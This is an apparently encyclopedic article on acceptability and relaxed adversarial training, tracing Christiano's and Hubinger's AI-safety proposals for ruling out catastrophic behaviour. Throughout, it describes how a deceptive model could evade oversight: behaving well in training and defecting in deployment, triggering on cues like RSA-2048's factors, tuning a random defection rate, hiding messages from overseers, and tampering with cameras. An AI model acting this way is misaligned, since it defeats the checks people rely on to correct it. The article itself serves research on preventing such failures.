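# Acceptability and relaxed adversarial training: guaranteeing only that an AI system never behaves unacceptably

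## Average-case training and worst-case guarantees

Acceptability and relaxed adversarial training are ideas from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, whom he mentored there, developed them around 2019. Acceptability is a deliberately modest target. The system need only do its job well on average, but it must never behave in certain ruinous ways on any input. Relaxed adversarial training works towards that target by using an adversary to look for situations in which the system would misbehave. The adversary may describe such a situation without producing it in full. Both ideas respond to a gap in ordinary training, which rewards good average performance but does very little to prevent rare disasters.

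### What a low average loss leaves out

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as a question or the description of an engineering project, into an output. Developers choose a loss function, which gives worse outputs higher scores. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples, finds a small change to the parameters that would lower the batch's average loss, and makes that change. If this goes well, the model also has a low average loss on new examples of the same sort. This is an average-case guarantee, meaning assurance about mean performance on inputs from a given distribution (a mix of cases in fixed proportions). A worst-case guarantee is assurance that the model does not fail badly on any input it could meet, however rare.

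A model can have a low average loss and still fail disastrously on rare inputs. Suppose it gives a disastrous answer to one input in ten million, with a loss a thousand times the usual. These answers raise the average loss by only one part in ten thousand, which a slight improvement in spelling could offset. If no such input appears during training, gradient descent has no disastrous answer to correct. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe but would be catastrophic if it proposed something like a doomsday device even once.

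A model that fails once in ten million requests will fail about a hundred times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast beyond the test set because a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of queries. The problem persists, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes severe behaviours that ordinary prompts seldom trigger and that average-case evaluation therefore does not show.

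Rare inputs are one problem for average-case training, and a change in the mix of inputs is another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the training loss can't show which goal the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

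### Low stakes and high stakes

Most of this hardly matters when each mistake does little harm. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A program that sorts a company's incoming mail would qualify. If it does badly in the week a new kind of letter appears, the developers retrain it on those letters, and the total harm is small. The definition also requires that no AI system be able to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from people, since people may then be unable to retrain it.

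Christiano formalizes the low-stakes goal for a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming every later decision is good, and let k be the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is to end up within O(ρk√T) of what a fully aligned model, one that does what its operators intend, would have achieved. Because the bound grows with √T, going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies the permitted shortfall by only ten, so the permitted shortfall per decision shrinks. But the bound also grows with ρk, roughly the damage that can happen before retraining, so if one decision can destroy everything of value, a system could do that and still meet the bound.

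Christiano's case that ordinary training can reach this goal is partly heuristic. Gradient descent provably satisfies a bound of this kind when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global one). Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but he expects something similar to hold anyway. He also doesn't think low stakes guarantee safety, because a world in which every change is slow can still deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand.

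*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance at the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid altogether. Retraining after a catastrophic failure is no help, because a single failure may be irreversible, so any assurance that the system will avoid one must exist before deployment.

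### Adversaries, overseers and deceptive models

Adversarial training is a natural response to rare failures. An adversary (a person, a program or another model) searches for inputs on which the model fails, the developers train the model on those inputs, and the search starts again. Ziegler and colleagues used a deliberately simple task, continuing a three-sentence story without injuring any character. They used a classifier to filter out endings in which a character is injured. Contractors wrote injurious endings that the classifier wrongly passed as harmless, and the team added those endings to the training data. The contractors then repeated the process with the new classifier.

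The overseer is the human, model or combination of the two that judges whether behaviour is acceptable. In the story task, the overseers were contractors who labelled texts as injurious or not. Ziegler and colleagues assume that such oversight can recognise a catastrophe in any example but costs too much to run on everything. People might closely check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training but could not check hundreds of millions in deployment, so the model itself has to be reliable.

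Injuries in short stories are easy to spot, but an overseer who knows less than the model could approve a chemical plant design with a fatal flaw. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes Christiano's proposed remedy, amplification, in which a human splits a hard question into subquestions, gives those to copies of the model and uses their answers to decide on a final one. For the plant, one copy might work out the highest pressure in each vessel while another checks whether the relief valves can handle it. The model then learns to predict the combined system's answers, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes the combined system as Amp(M), meaning a human answering a question with access to the model M. The hope is that Amp(M) will remain more capable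 than M, because it has everything M has plus a human. Hubinger acknowledges that even a stronger overseer could miss deception, since hiding a flaw may be easier than finding one.

A deceptive model behaves well in training because it expects to pursue another goal later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent on a 3×3 grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the developers can modify the agent only after the first two. A wrong move in either of those runs leads to a modification that replaces its goal with A. Going to B in the first run therefore gets the agent there only once, whereas going to A in the first two runs lets it reach B in the other three. An agent that knows these facts does best by going to A until training ends.

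"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) names three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend across changes to its parameters, the model must have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The paper argued that training could produce such models but did not show that it does, and its grid example illustrates the logic without using a trained system. The possibility is still a problem for adversarial training, because an adversary that judges only by behaviour cannot distinguish a deceptive model from a well-meaning one unless it finds an input that the model takes for the real world.

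### How little a clean record proves

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) contains a short calculation of how much assurance training provides if the adversary finds no unacceptable behavior.

The model takes n steps in training and m steps in deployment. At every step it behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p, and the steps are independent: this is the iid assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Before seeing any evidence, treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. After n acceptable steps, Bayes' rule weights each value of p by pⁿ, the chance that a model with that p would have kept a clean record. Scaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the density (n+1)pⁿ, known as the Beta(n+1, 1) distribution. A model with a given p gets through all m deployment steps without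 an unacceptable act with probability pᵐ. Averaging that over the possible values of p gives

∫₀¹ pᵐ · (n+1)pⁿ dp = (n+1)/(m+n+1),

and the chance of at least one unacceptable act is what remains:

1 − (n+1)/(m+n+1) = m/(m+n+1).

If n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000,000, the chance of a failure in deployment is 1,000,000/2,000,001, or about one half, even after a million training steps without a fault. If deployment is only m = 10,000 steps, the chance falls to 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. The chance depends on the ratio of deployment steps to training steps, which is high for a widely used system. With a billion deployment steps, the same training record leaves a 99.9% chance of a failure.

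The uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it initially gives a model that misbehaves half the time as much weight as one that almost never does. Hubinger calls the prior conservative for this reason. A more favourable prior helps, but it has to be very strong. A prior of the form Beta(a, 1) changes the formula to m/(m+n+a), which has about the same effect as adding a to the number of clean steps already passed. Reducing the roughly 50% chance of failure to 1% requires a to be 98 million. Nearly all of the assurance then comes from the prior rather than from the million real tests.

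Continuing to train during deployment does not remove the problem either. Hubinger distinguishes the n steps, where unacceptable behaviour is recoverable, from the m steps, where it is not, and a useful system will at some point face decisions of the unrecoverable kind. The risk of disaster falls considerably if people can survive some failures. If disaster requires d unacceptable acts at any time during deployment, Hubinger estimates from numerical experiments that its probability is roughly εᵈ, where ε is the probability of a single unacceptable act. With ε at 1% and d = 2, that is about one in ten thousand.

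All of these figures depend on the iid assumption, which is hard to satisfy because it requires that the model cannot detect any difference between training and deployment. Deployment comes after training, so the date alone may let a model tell them apart, particularly if its training data includes a lot of dated web text. This may not matter for a model that only errs occasionally, but a deceptive model could use the difference as a cue to misbehave. It could also practise conditional defection, misbehaving only under a condition that is easy to check but hard for an adversary to produce.

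Even if developers made training and deployment indistinguishable, a deceptive model could still defect at random, with some chance that its first defection falls in deployment. If it behaves acceptably with probability p at each step, it survives n steps of training with probability pⁿ and then defects at least once in m steps of deployment with probability 1 − pᵐ. The model maximizes its chance of doing both by choosing p so that pᵐ = n/(m+n). If it passes training, it then defects in deployment with probability m/(m+n). This is almost exactly the earlier result, but it follows from the model's choice of p and requires no prior. Hubinger adds that even this could be optimistic, because a deceptive model might save its defections for the inputs it treats as most important, and those could be the ones where defection does the most harm.

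### Two meanings of "worst case"

So far, "worst case" has meant the worst input to one particular model. Alignment researchers also use the phrase to mean the worst way the facts about training might turn out, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) starts from the fact that nobody knows in detail what large neural networks will learn or how they will generalise. Christiano therefore looks for a training algorithm that, whatever networks learn and however they generalise, avoids what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. A single plausible story of failure is enough to reject a candidate. His first example is a system that plans by searching for futures that human raters like when they watch predicted camera footage. The system may understand the world better than the raters do,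 and so find a plan that tampers with the cameras to show them false footage that they like. He does not know if or when this would happen, but the story contradicts nothing he knows, so he rejects the algorithm. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes this test at 25 to 50%.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the injury experiment, separates several reasons for such pessimism in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). One is that something is optimising against you. If a misaligned model is searching for a way past its checks, blocking most of the ways achieves little, because it will use one that remains. Another is that most of the available options are bad, and Shlegeris thinks people often make mistakes when they reason about this. Gradient descent does not search for dangerous models. If half of the models it might produce are aligned, there is an even chance of getting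 an aligned one, so the risk depends on how common the dangerous ones are, not on whether any exist. A further reason is that a solution designed for hard conditions also works in easier ones. Cryptographers therefore assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though this is usually false. Shlegeris puts some work on relaxed adversarial training in this category, since it assumes that researchers have no tools for reading a model's internals, though few of them expect this to be true.

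A worst-case guarantee can cover all inputs to a finished model or all possible outcomes of training. Pessimism about inputs is literally justified if the model might be deceptive, because it could be looking for the one input that gets past its overseers. Pessimism about training outcomes is mostly a way of choosing problems, and a researcher can drop it when evidence about real networks comes in. Neither guarantee implies the other. Researchers could check a very small network on every possible input and still have no method that works for a large one. An algorithm that never produces a scheming model could still produce one that makes a serious mistake on a rare input, since Christiano's definition of egregious misalignment excludes honest mistakes.

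## 2016 to 2018: Separating catastrophic failures from ordinary mistakes

In 2016, some safety researchers already wanted more than good average performance. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. That standard is hard to meet if it covers every wrong turn and clumsy translation. In May 2016, Christiano proposed a weaker requirement that covered only catastrophes, meaning events so bad that people are unwilling to let them happen even once, and left all other mistakes to ordinary training. His example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Braking too early would be an ordinary mistake, which only loses the car some reward.

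### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano called the problem learning with catastrophes. An agent acts in a series of episodes, such as car journeys. Each episode produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers also have an oracle, perhaps a quality-assurance analyst, that labels any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent's first real journey. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real journey, because nobody has time to review each action before the car takes it.

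If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm has failed, and no later reward makes up for it. Christiano therefore scores an algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs. The algorithm only has to match the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. He also describes a batch version, in which the agent first trains on a large number of episodes. Both scores count only what happens after this training, so catastrophes during it are not penalized.

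The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Without the plausibility condition, an adversary could make any self-driving car fail by showing it camera footage that no real road could produce. The decision condition is needed because Christiano assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this can't be true if the environment can do anything and the oracle looks only at outcomes, since the environment could drop a bridge on the car however it drives. The oracle would have to judge whether the agent's actions would knowably cause something bad. The guarantee would then leave out catastrophes nobody could have foreseen, but an agent could meet it.

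A human can be the oracle for a weak system, but for a powerful one Christiano wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the agent. The team would also need a solution to what he called informed oversight. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes this as the problem of training a system to produce, along with its action, a report that helps an overseer evaluate that action. In its example, a system writes a story and hides a secret message in it. As the story gets longer, the time needed to find the message might grow exponentially while the time needed to hide it grows only polynomially, so even a system less capable than its overseer might get a message past it.

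### Hardening, and the price of a judgement

With unlimited calls to the oracle, the problem has a simple solution, which Christiano called hardening. Before each episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment and show the oracle every transcript. If one is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Once a full search finds no catastrophic transcripts, the agent proceeds to the real episode. This process always finishes if the agent is a competent learner. The number of catastrophic transcripts the agent must learn from is at most the time it needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

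The search is difficult because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the number of observations. An agent that receives only 100 yes-or-no observations in an episode could see any of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sequences. An oracle that judged a billion transcripts a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Real oracles are much slower than that, as experiments on Atari games showed. In 2017, Evans's *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* defined a catastrophe as an action that a human overseer considers "unacceptable under any circumstances". Going off the road and hitting a pedestrian qualifies, whereas driving too slowly is only sub-optimal. Evans was concerned with systems that learn in the real world, so he wanted no catastrophes during training either. Christiano's main version is just as strict about real episodes, and only his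 batch version tolerates catastrophes while the agent trains. In the Atari experiments, a human watched the agent play and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. After about four hours, the team trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human and take over.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a forbidden zone. The human labelled 120 catastrophes, viewing about 166 frames for each one at 0.8 seconds per frame, which comes to 120 × 166 × 0.8 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours. Labelling was this quick because an untrained agent constantly heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, catastrophic attempts fell to about one in 10,000 frames. Evans estimated that with an agent trained beforehand to avoid the zone, at one attempt per 100,000 frames, the same 120 examples would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days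 of nonstop labelling, to teach a very simple concept. Finding examples of misbehaviour therefore takes more human labour as the agent's behaviour improves.

The same experiments give reason not to rely on large penalties. Agents that were heavily penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them learned to avoid them most of the time, but their catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. The blocked agent also kept forgetting to avoid catastrophic actions. Even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of attempting one drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped completely only when the team switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. The Blocker stopped every attempt over ten million frames of Pong, but in Road Runner it reduced catastrophes without eliminating them.

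### Red teams

Christiano replaced exhaustive search with a second agent, B, that plays the part of the environment. The agent in training, A, chooses actions, B chooses what A observes, and B wins if the oracle labels the resulting transcript catastrophic. Before each real episode, A and B play until B has lost N games in a row. Each time B wins, the developers add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1. Each time B loses, B receives −1. The oracle has to judge only the games that A and B play.

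The guarantee depends on B's skill. Christiano hoped that if B could not produce a catastrophe, the real environment could not either, but B may be bad at the game. N also has to be large, because against a B that wins 1% of its games, A still gets through 100 in a row about 37% of the time. He thought the approach had serious problems and would not work on its own, though he expected it to combine well with other techniques. He later suggested keeping the term "red team" for a group of humans, or a powerful and hopefully aligned AI, that acts as an adversary for adversarial training or development. According to *Redwood Research's current project*, he also suggested the kind of project that Ziegler and colleagues carried out on stories describing injuries.

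### How good the adversary has to be

*Online Learning 2* (2016) develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's that gives this dependence a mathematical form. A learner must choose one of several complete policies, called arms. On any input, an arm has a reward R and a catastrophic risk C, both between 0 and 1, and the learner's payoff is R − C/τ. The risk tolerance τ is tiny, so a catastrophe lowers the payoff far more than any reward can raise it. In an exploration phase, the learner may pick catastrophic arms and observe the results, because the catastrophes are only simulated or humans merely evaluate them. It must then commit to one arm for deployment.

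Ordinary sampling is very slow here, because payoffs range from 1 down to −1/τ and the number of tests grows with 1/τ. Taylor proposed letting the learner sample from a guess at each arm's true risk distribution, which is the distribution of inputs given that the arm causes a catastrophe on them. The guess can be poor, provided it contains "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives every such input at least 1/a of its true weight, for some known number a.

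A simplified version of the argument shows why this helps. The true risk distribution puts all its weight on catastrophic inputs, so the guess puts at least 1/a of its weight there. A dangerous arm will therefore cause a catastrophe at least once every a draws on average, however rare its catastrophes would be in deployment. If a is 1,000, a dangerous arm has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting through 7,000 draws without a catastrophe. If it fails catastrophically on one ordinary input in a billion, testing it on random ordinary inputs would take about seven billion of them to give the same confidence. The full proof also caps the penalty for risky arms and shows that an arm that is nearly best under the capped payoff is nearly best under the original one.

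This works only if the grain of truth holds for every arm and every input, which may be very hard to achieve, according to the write-up. The learner must also know the distribution of inputs in deployment, and exploration must be harmless, which it is not if the system can escape its simulation. Most importantly, a must be small enough to be useful. The method overcomes the rarity of failures only if the red team knows roughly where to look, because otherwise a is enormous and the method saves nothing.

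A follow-up dropped the fixed distribution and the separate exploration phase. At every step an adversary sets the rewards and risks, and the learner sometimes uses the step as a check, seeing the result but earning nothing. Over T steps, both the number of checks and the total shortfall grow in proportion to T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. Ignoring constants, this means checking 10% of a million steps but only 1% of a trillion. The learner needs estimates of how often to check that are never too low and whose sum is too high by at most a constant factor. One arm must also be free of risk at every step. Many systems can meet this condition by doing nothing, but a car moving at speed cannot.

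### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018 Christiano narrowed the target again by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it meets a situation it does not know how to handle. It may behave erratically or serve an attacker who has found a weakness. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Benign failures can still be very dangerous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but only malign failures systematically work against human values, and they are an existential risk even if nothing else in the world is dangerous. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable altogether.

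The line between ordinary incompetence and malign failure is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If incompetence makes the prediction slightly wrong, the system searches hard for something the person does not want, which is a malign failure.

Christiano hoped to draw a sharper line between catastrophic failures and ordinary mistakes by aiming for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. Roughly, a corrigible system keeps people informed and lets them correct it or switch it off. If it misjudges how someone wants their house redecorated, they may dislike the result but can tell it to stop. A system that single-mindedly pursued its own prediction of what they want would have a reason to prevent them from interfering. Misunderstanding what people want therefore does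 less harm in a corrigible system, and a failure is malign only if the system works against correction. He described this hope as highly speculative.

He also assumed an overseer considerably smarter than the model, which amplification was supposed to supply. Such an overseer could plausibly recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output, so the goal became a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophically bad. He suspected that safety researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a model much smarter than its overseer.

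### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Christiano listed three groups of existing techniques for reaching this goal and named the main obstacle to each. The obstacle for adversarial training is that the adversary can always miss something. He imagined that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th failure would then take about 388 days, so a year of searching finds 24. If the developers then deploy a thousand copies, and each meets new situations as fast as the search did, the copies will run into 34 failures within a year, ten of which training never corrected. Searching a thousand times longer before release would find those ten, but the next thousandfold increase in use would expose ten more. Christiano expected nature to be many times more complex than any training procedure, so he regarded such failures as inevitable if developers did nothing more than make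 the adversary search harder.

He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. Amplification could make it more capable. Developers could simplify the model's inputs so that an adversary can fake them convincingly. Tools for reading the model's internals could point to likely failures. The adversary could also win merely by getting the model to think in a way that looks likely to end in catastrophe under other conditions. It could even control some of the model's internal computation directly, but this control needs limits, because an adversary with full control can make even a safe model fail.

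Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano named two problems with it: proving anything about a large network is extremely hard, and nobody has a precise statement of what to prove. He thought the proof might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and it satisfies the property by a wide margin. The missing specification seemed to him the worse problem. Developers could use a slow, reliable model of the overseer as the specification and verify a fast model against it, but the slow model must itself be trustworthy. Amplification might help to build such a model step by step, starting from a stage simple enough to check.

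Christiano also suggested doing without a specification by giving the adversary more freedom than any real input allows, which can make a proof easier. For example, take a program that computes x(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1, and say it fails if the result exceeds 2. We can't check every x, because there are infinitely many. But if the adversary can choose the two occurrences of x separately, as x and y, the expression becomes x(1 − y). This is linear in each variable, so its largest value lies at one of the four corners, where x and y are each 0 or 1. Checking these shows that it never exceeds 1, so no real x can make the program fail. If the threshold were 0.5, however, the adversary would win by choosing x = 1 and y = 0, even though no real x gives more than 0.25. Relaxing the adversary can therefore lead us to reject a safe system. He proposed extending a catastrophe-checker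 to these unreal attacks and training an adversary against it. If the adversary found no failure, that would be statistical evidence of safety rather than a traditional proof. His 2019 proposal to let an adversary describe inputs is similar.

Transparency means looking inside the model to see what it would do and why. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who evolve humans in a simulation to obtain a mathematician. The humans they extract solve every problem faithfully, especially after the aliens spend several generations removing anyone who does not, so they appear perfectly reliable in behavioural tests. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

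He thought transparency had a better chance against malign failures than benign ones. Gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only if that part is used on training data. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use parts of the model that were active in training, in conditions that lead them to cause harm. Overseers could then study the model's behaviour on actual training data without analysing everything it might do. He warned that this argument was subtle and easy to get wrong.

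Overseers may also need to be much smarter than a model to understand it, which is again a job for amplification. If developers repeatedly train away the failures they understand, they may end up with a model whose remaining failures are exactly the ones they can't understand. Christiano advised using transparency this way only with a great deal of faith in the tools. Otherwise, he advised, a team that discovers one potential catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

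A commenter on these proposals doubted that any of them could provide a guarantee. An adversary with enough help might find every failure, but the developers would also need a strong argument that it had done so, and it was hard to see where one would come from. Transparency tools have the same weakness, since nobody can show that they reveal every way of failing in a form people understand. The commenter also expected verification to need far more queries than training, and the gap to widen as the environment becomes more complex. The reply was that the gap need not exist if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up nearly all of the model's capacity, and the commenter agreed. The more serious doubt, about how to know that the search is complete, went unanswered. In the calculation with 2ᴺ seconds, for example, a developer who has found 24 failures cannot tell from the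 search alone whether there are 24 or 34.

### Whether a wide margin is cheap

Much of the disagreement came out in 2018, in an online discussion of Christiano's research agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected gradient descent to produce functions full of "weird squiggles", meaning strange behaviour on inputs that look typical of the training data. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

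Christiano replied that he needed only a model that never fails catastrophically, not one that reproduces the intended behaviour in every detail. Such a model could keep a very wide margin around anything irreversibly destructive. For example, a model that refuses every request to delete a backup would sometimes be annoying, but it would not need to find the exact boundary between good and bad deletions. He hoped that doing the task while keeping this margin would not be much harder for a model than doing the task alone, and that developers could tell a model that keeps the margin from one that would fail catastrophically in some case. The unacceptable actions he had in mind were ones well optimised to break the training process, and he thought avoiding them was an "easy" property for a model to have.

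One participant objected that this seemed incompatible with using AI for anything as large as preventing nuclear war. Splitting a large task into many small decisions protects against independent errors. If three copies of a model each err independently 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all three rely on the same false belief, they err together, and voting leaves the error rate at 1%. The participant thought correlated errors were more likely, so avoiding catastrophe would involve all of the AI's reasoning and could not be a bounded part of the problem. The objection is persuasive if "catastrophe" covers any disastrous outcome. It has less force against the narrower property Christiano described, because a system that never tries to escape correction can still give bad advice about nuclear war.

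The same participant put a second objection formally. Let π be the agent's policy, which maps each observation o to a distribution over actions a. Christiano's two aims, average performance and the avoidance of catastrophe, amount to maximising

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max over o of c(o, π(o)).

Here f scores a single action, the average is over observations drawn from some distribution, and c measures how catastrophic the policy is on a given observation. The first term averages the scores of separate decisions, and the second takes the worst case. Neither term can express the many things people want that depend on several decisions together.

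Computer programs are an example, because one wrong character can make a program crash. Imagine two agents that each write ten programs, one character at a time, and get 90% of the characters right. One writes nine perfect programs and one that is entirely wrong. The other spreads its errors evenly across all ten, so none of them runs. Both have the same average score per character, and neither has typed a catastrophic character, so V rates them equally. How much a wrong character matters also depends on the earlier ones, since another mistake does no harm in a program that is already broken. The participant added cases in which several copies of an AI have to meet at the same place, or in which an AI has to behave predictably across similar situations. Scoring whole episodes instead of single actions leaves the same problem between episodes, because their combined value can depend on how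 they fit together.

Christiano answered that the overseer should score each decision by its marginal impact, the difference it makes given everything else. The overseer can penalise the first wrong character heavily because it ruins a program that would otherwise have worked. But if a prize requires three correct answers and the agent currently gets none, one correct answer changes nothing, and training may get stuck. He left such cases to the overseer, which could score a decision by how valuable it would be to the finished system rather than by its immediate effect. He also regarded predictability as a separate problem, like being good at chess, though he agreed that alignment techniques should not make it impossible.

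He meant the second term of the formula to stop importance weights from blowing up, not to make up for what the average leaves out. If one decision in a million matters a million times more than the others, an average must give it an enormous weight, and a training process that never samples it learns nothing about it. Ruling out catastrophes limits how much any one decision can matter, so training on the average can then work. He acknowledged that this would not hold in every case and that the result would not be the best policy by the overseer's own values. He was aiming only to prevent a class of failures that he considered alignment failures. His reply therefore leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a system that meets both aims can avoid those failures and still do less good than people hoped.

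### Trusting the overseer's successor

Another question was whether the overseer could pass its reliability on to the successor it trains in each round of amplification. Christiano wanted every system in the chain to perform well on average and never to work against its overseers. Another participant argued that these guarantees don't carry over from one system to the next. An overseer that performs well on average may still miss some obscure way in which its successor works against people, and its own good behaviour is no evidence that it would notice bad behaviour in another system. The chain therefore needs a third guarantee, that each overseer can detect when its successor violates any of the guarantees, including this one.

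Christiano answered that average performance would be enough if the overseer's own work included searching for inputs on which its successor behaves malignly. During training, the amplified system does this search, and doing it well means finding such an input with reasonably high probability if any exist. The participant suggested that an overseer could do well on average over many possible successors but fail on the one it actually trains. Christiano replied that he was not averaging over possible successors. About half of the tasks he would give the overseer are attempts to verify the current agent, repeated as the agent changes, so an overseer that always failed at verification would fail on about half of its work even if it did everything else perfectly.

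The participant then asked how it helped for most agents in the sequence to be benign if a few were not. Christiano proposed freezing an agent that seems safe and running the certification on it for much longer. This deals with agents that change during training, but it still assumes that a learnable model can do most of the verification, and he agreed that someone would have to show that the overseer's job is not too hard. Without that restriction, he wrote, adversarial training would probably work fine. He did not think developers could literally ask the overseer for an input on which the agent misbehaves, and he called finding a workable version of that request an important research goal.

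## 2019: Christiano's acceptability condition and the search over descriptions of inputs

In 2019 Christiano published *Worst-case guarantees*, an updated version of his 2018 proposals. The guarantee he wanted was "basically corrigibility", but he now stated it more generally. He set out the conditions a property must meet for developers to demand it on every input, and he called such a property acceptability.

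### Enough, but not too much to ask

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on the proposal and quotes Christiano's two conditions on acceptability. The first is that people can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behavior on every input "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

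Sufficiency rules out properties that are too weak. Suppose developers guarantee that an AI engineering assistant never makes a grammatical error. That would be easy to require, but the assistant could still sabotage a power station once in ten million requests, even if its designs were good on average. A guarantee that it never proposes a weapon would be more useful, but the assistant could still copy itself onto a server where its developers couldn't switch it off. The property has to cover every kind of failure that good average performance would not excuse.

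Requiring acceptable behavior must not make the problem much harder, which rules out properties that are too strong. Optimality is the clearest example. An assistant that always gave the best possible answer would be good enough, but one that designs pumps well in 98% of cases is already valuable. Optimality would also require it to handle the other 2%, including garbled requests and problems that defeat every human engineer, so the hardest input would determine how hard the whole project is. "Declines every request" is also too strong, because a model with that property can't do the job.

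An honest mistake therefore has to count as acceptable. Otherwise, requiring acceptability would mean requiring the right answer every time, which is optimality. As in 2016, Christiano left ordinary mistakes to average-case training.

Doing nothing useful is also acceptable, which is a large part of why the requirement sacrifices little reward. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether a design would cross the line in one request out of a thousand, and it declines all of those. It loses the reward on at most 0.1% of its work. If the developers required optimality, the assistant couldn't do this, because declining a request it could have answered well is not optimal. A model that declined everything would pass the acceptability test, and only the demand for a high average reward would rule it out.

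The weak point is the claim that people can be happy with the result. As with the bad advice about nuclear war, the two guarantees together are enough only where people can survive the honest mistakes that a good average still permits. Hubinger's hope for the approach was similarly limited, because it depended on developers staying competitive while applying advanced machine learning only where there is a clear notion of acceptability.

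In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger adds two conditions: training must be able to find an acceptable model without great difficulty, and an amplified overseer must be able to verify without great difficulty that the model is acceptable. Christiano's condition that acceptability add little difficulty is about choosing an acceptable action, whereas Hubinger's are about producing and checking an acceptable model. A property can meet Christiano's condition and still be hard to verify. For example, a model that must never reveal the administrator's password gives up nothing by following that rule, because almost any sentence is an acceptable reply. Showing that a network with billions of parameters will never reveal the password, whatever anyone types, is much harder. Hubinger was looking for the sufficient property that is easiest to train and verify, and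 his candidates included corrigibility and myopia (caring only about the immediate task).

### A model that waits for two prime numbers

Training a model with acceptability in its loss function, so that unacceptable answers score badly, gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when deployment differs from training. Christiano therefore turned again to adversarial training, and wrote that the "most fundamental obstruction is implementing a good adversary". Building one is difficult partly because some dangerous inputs are hard to create in advance. For example, nobody can write out today, in complete detail, the messages and news that a model will receive in five years.

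Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring competition. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published as of 2019. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains these two primes. The model can check a proposed pair with a single multiplication, as in 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding the pair is much harder. Trying every possible divisor in turn could take around 10³⁰⁸ divisions, and although much better methods exist, none had factored a number close to this size.

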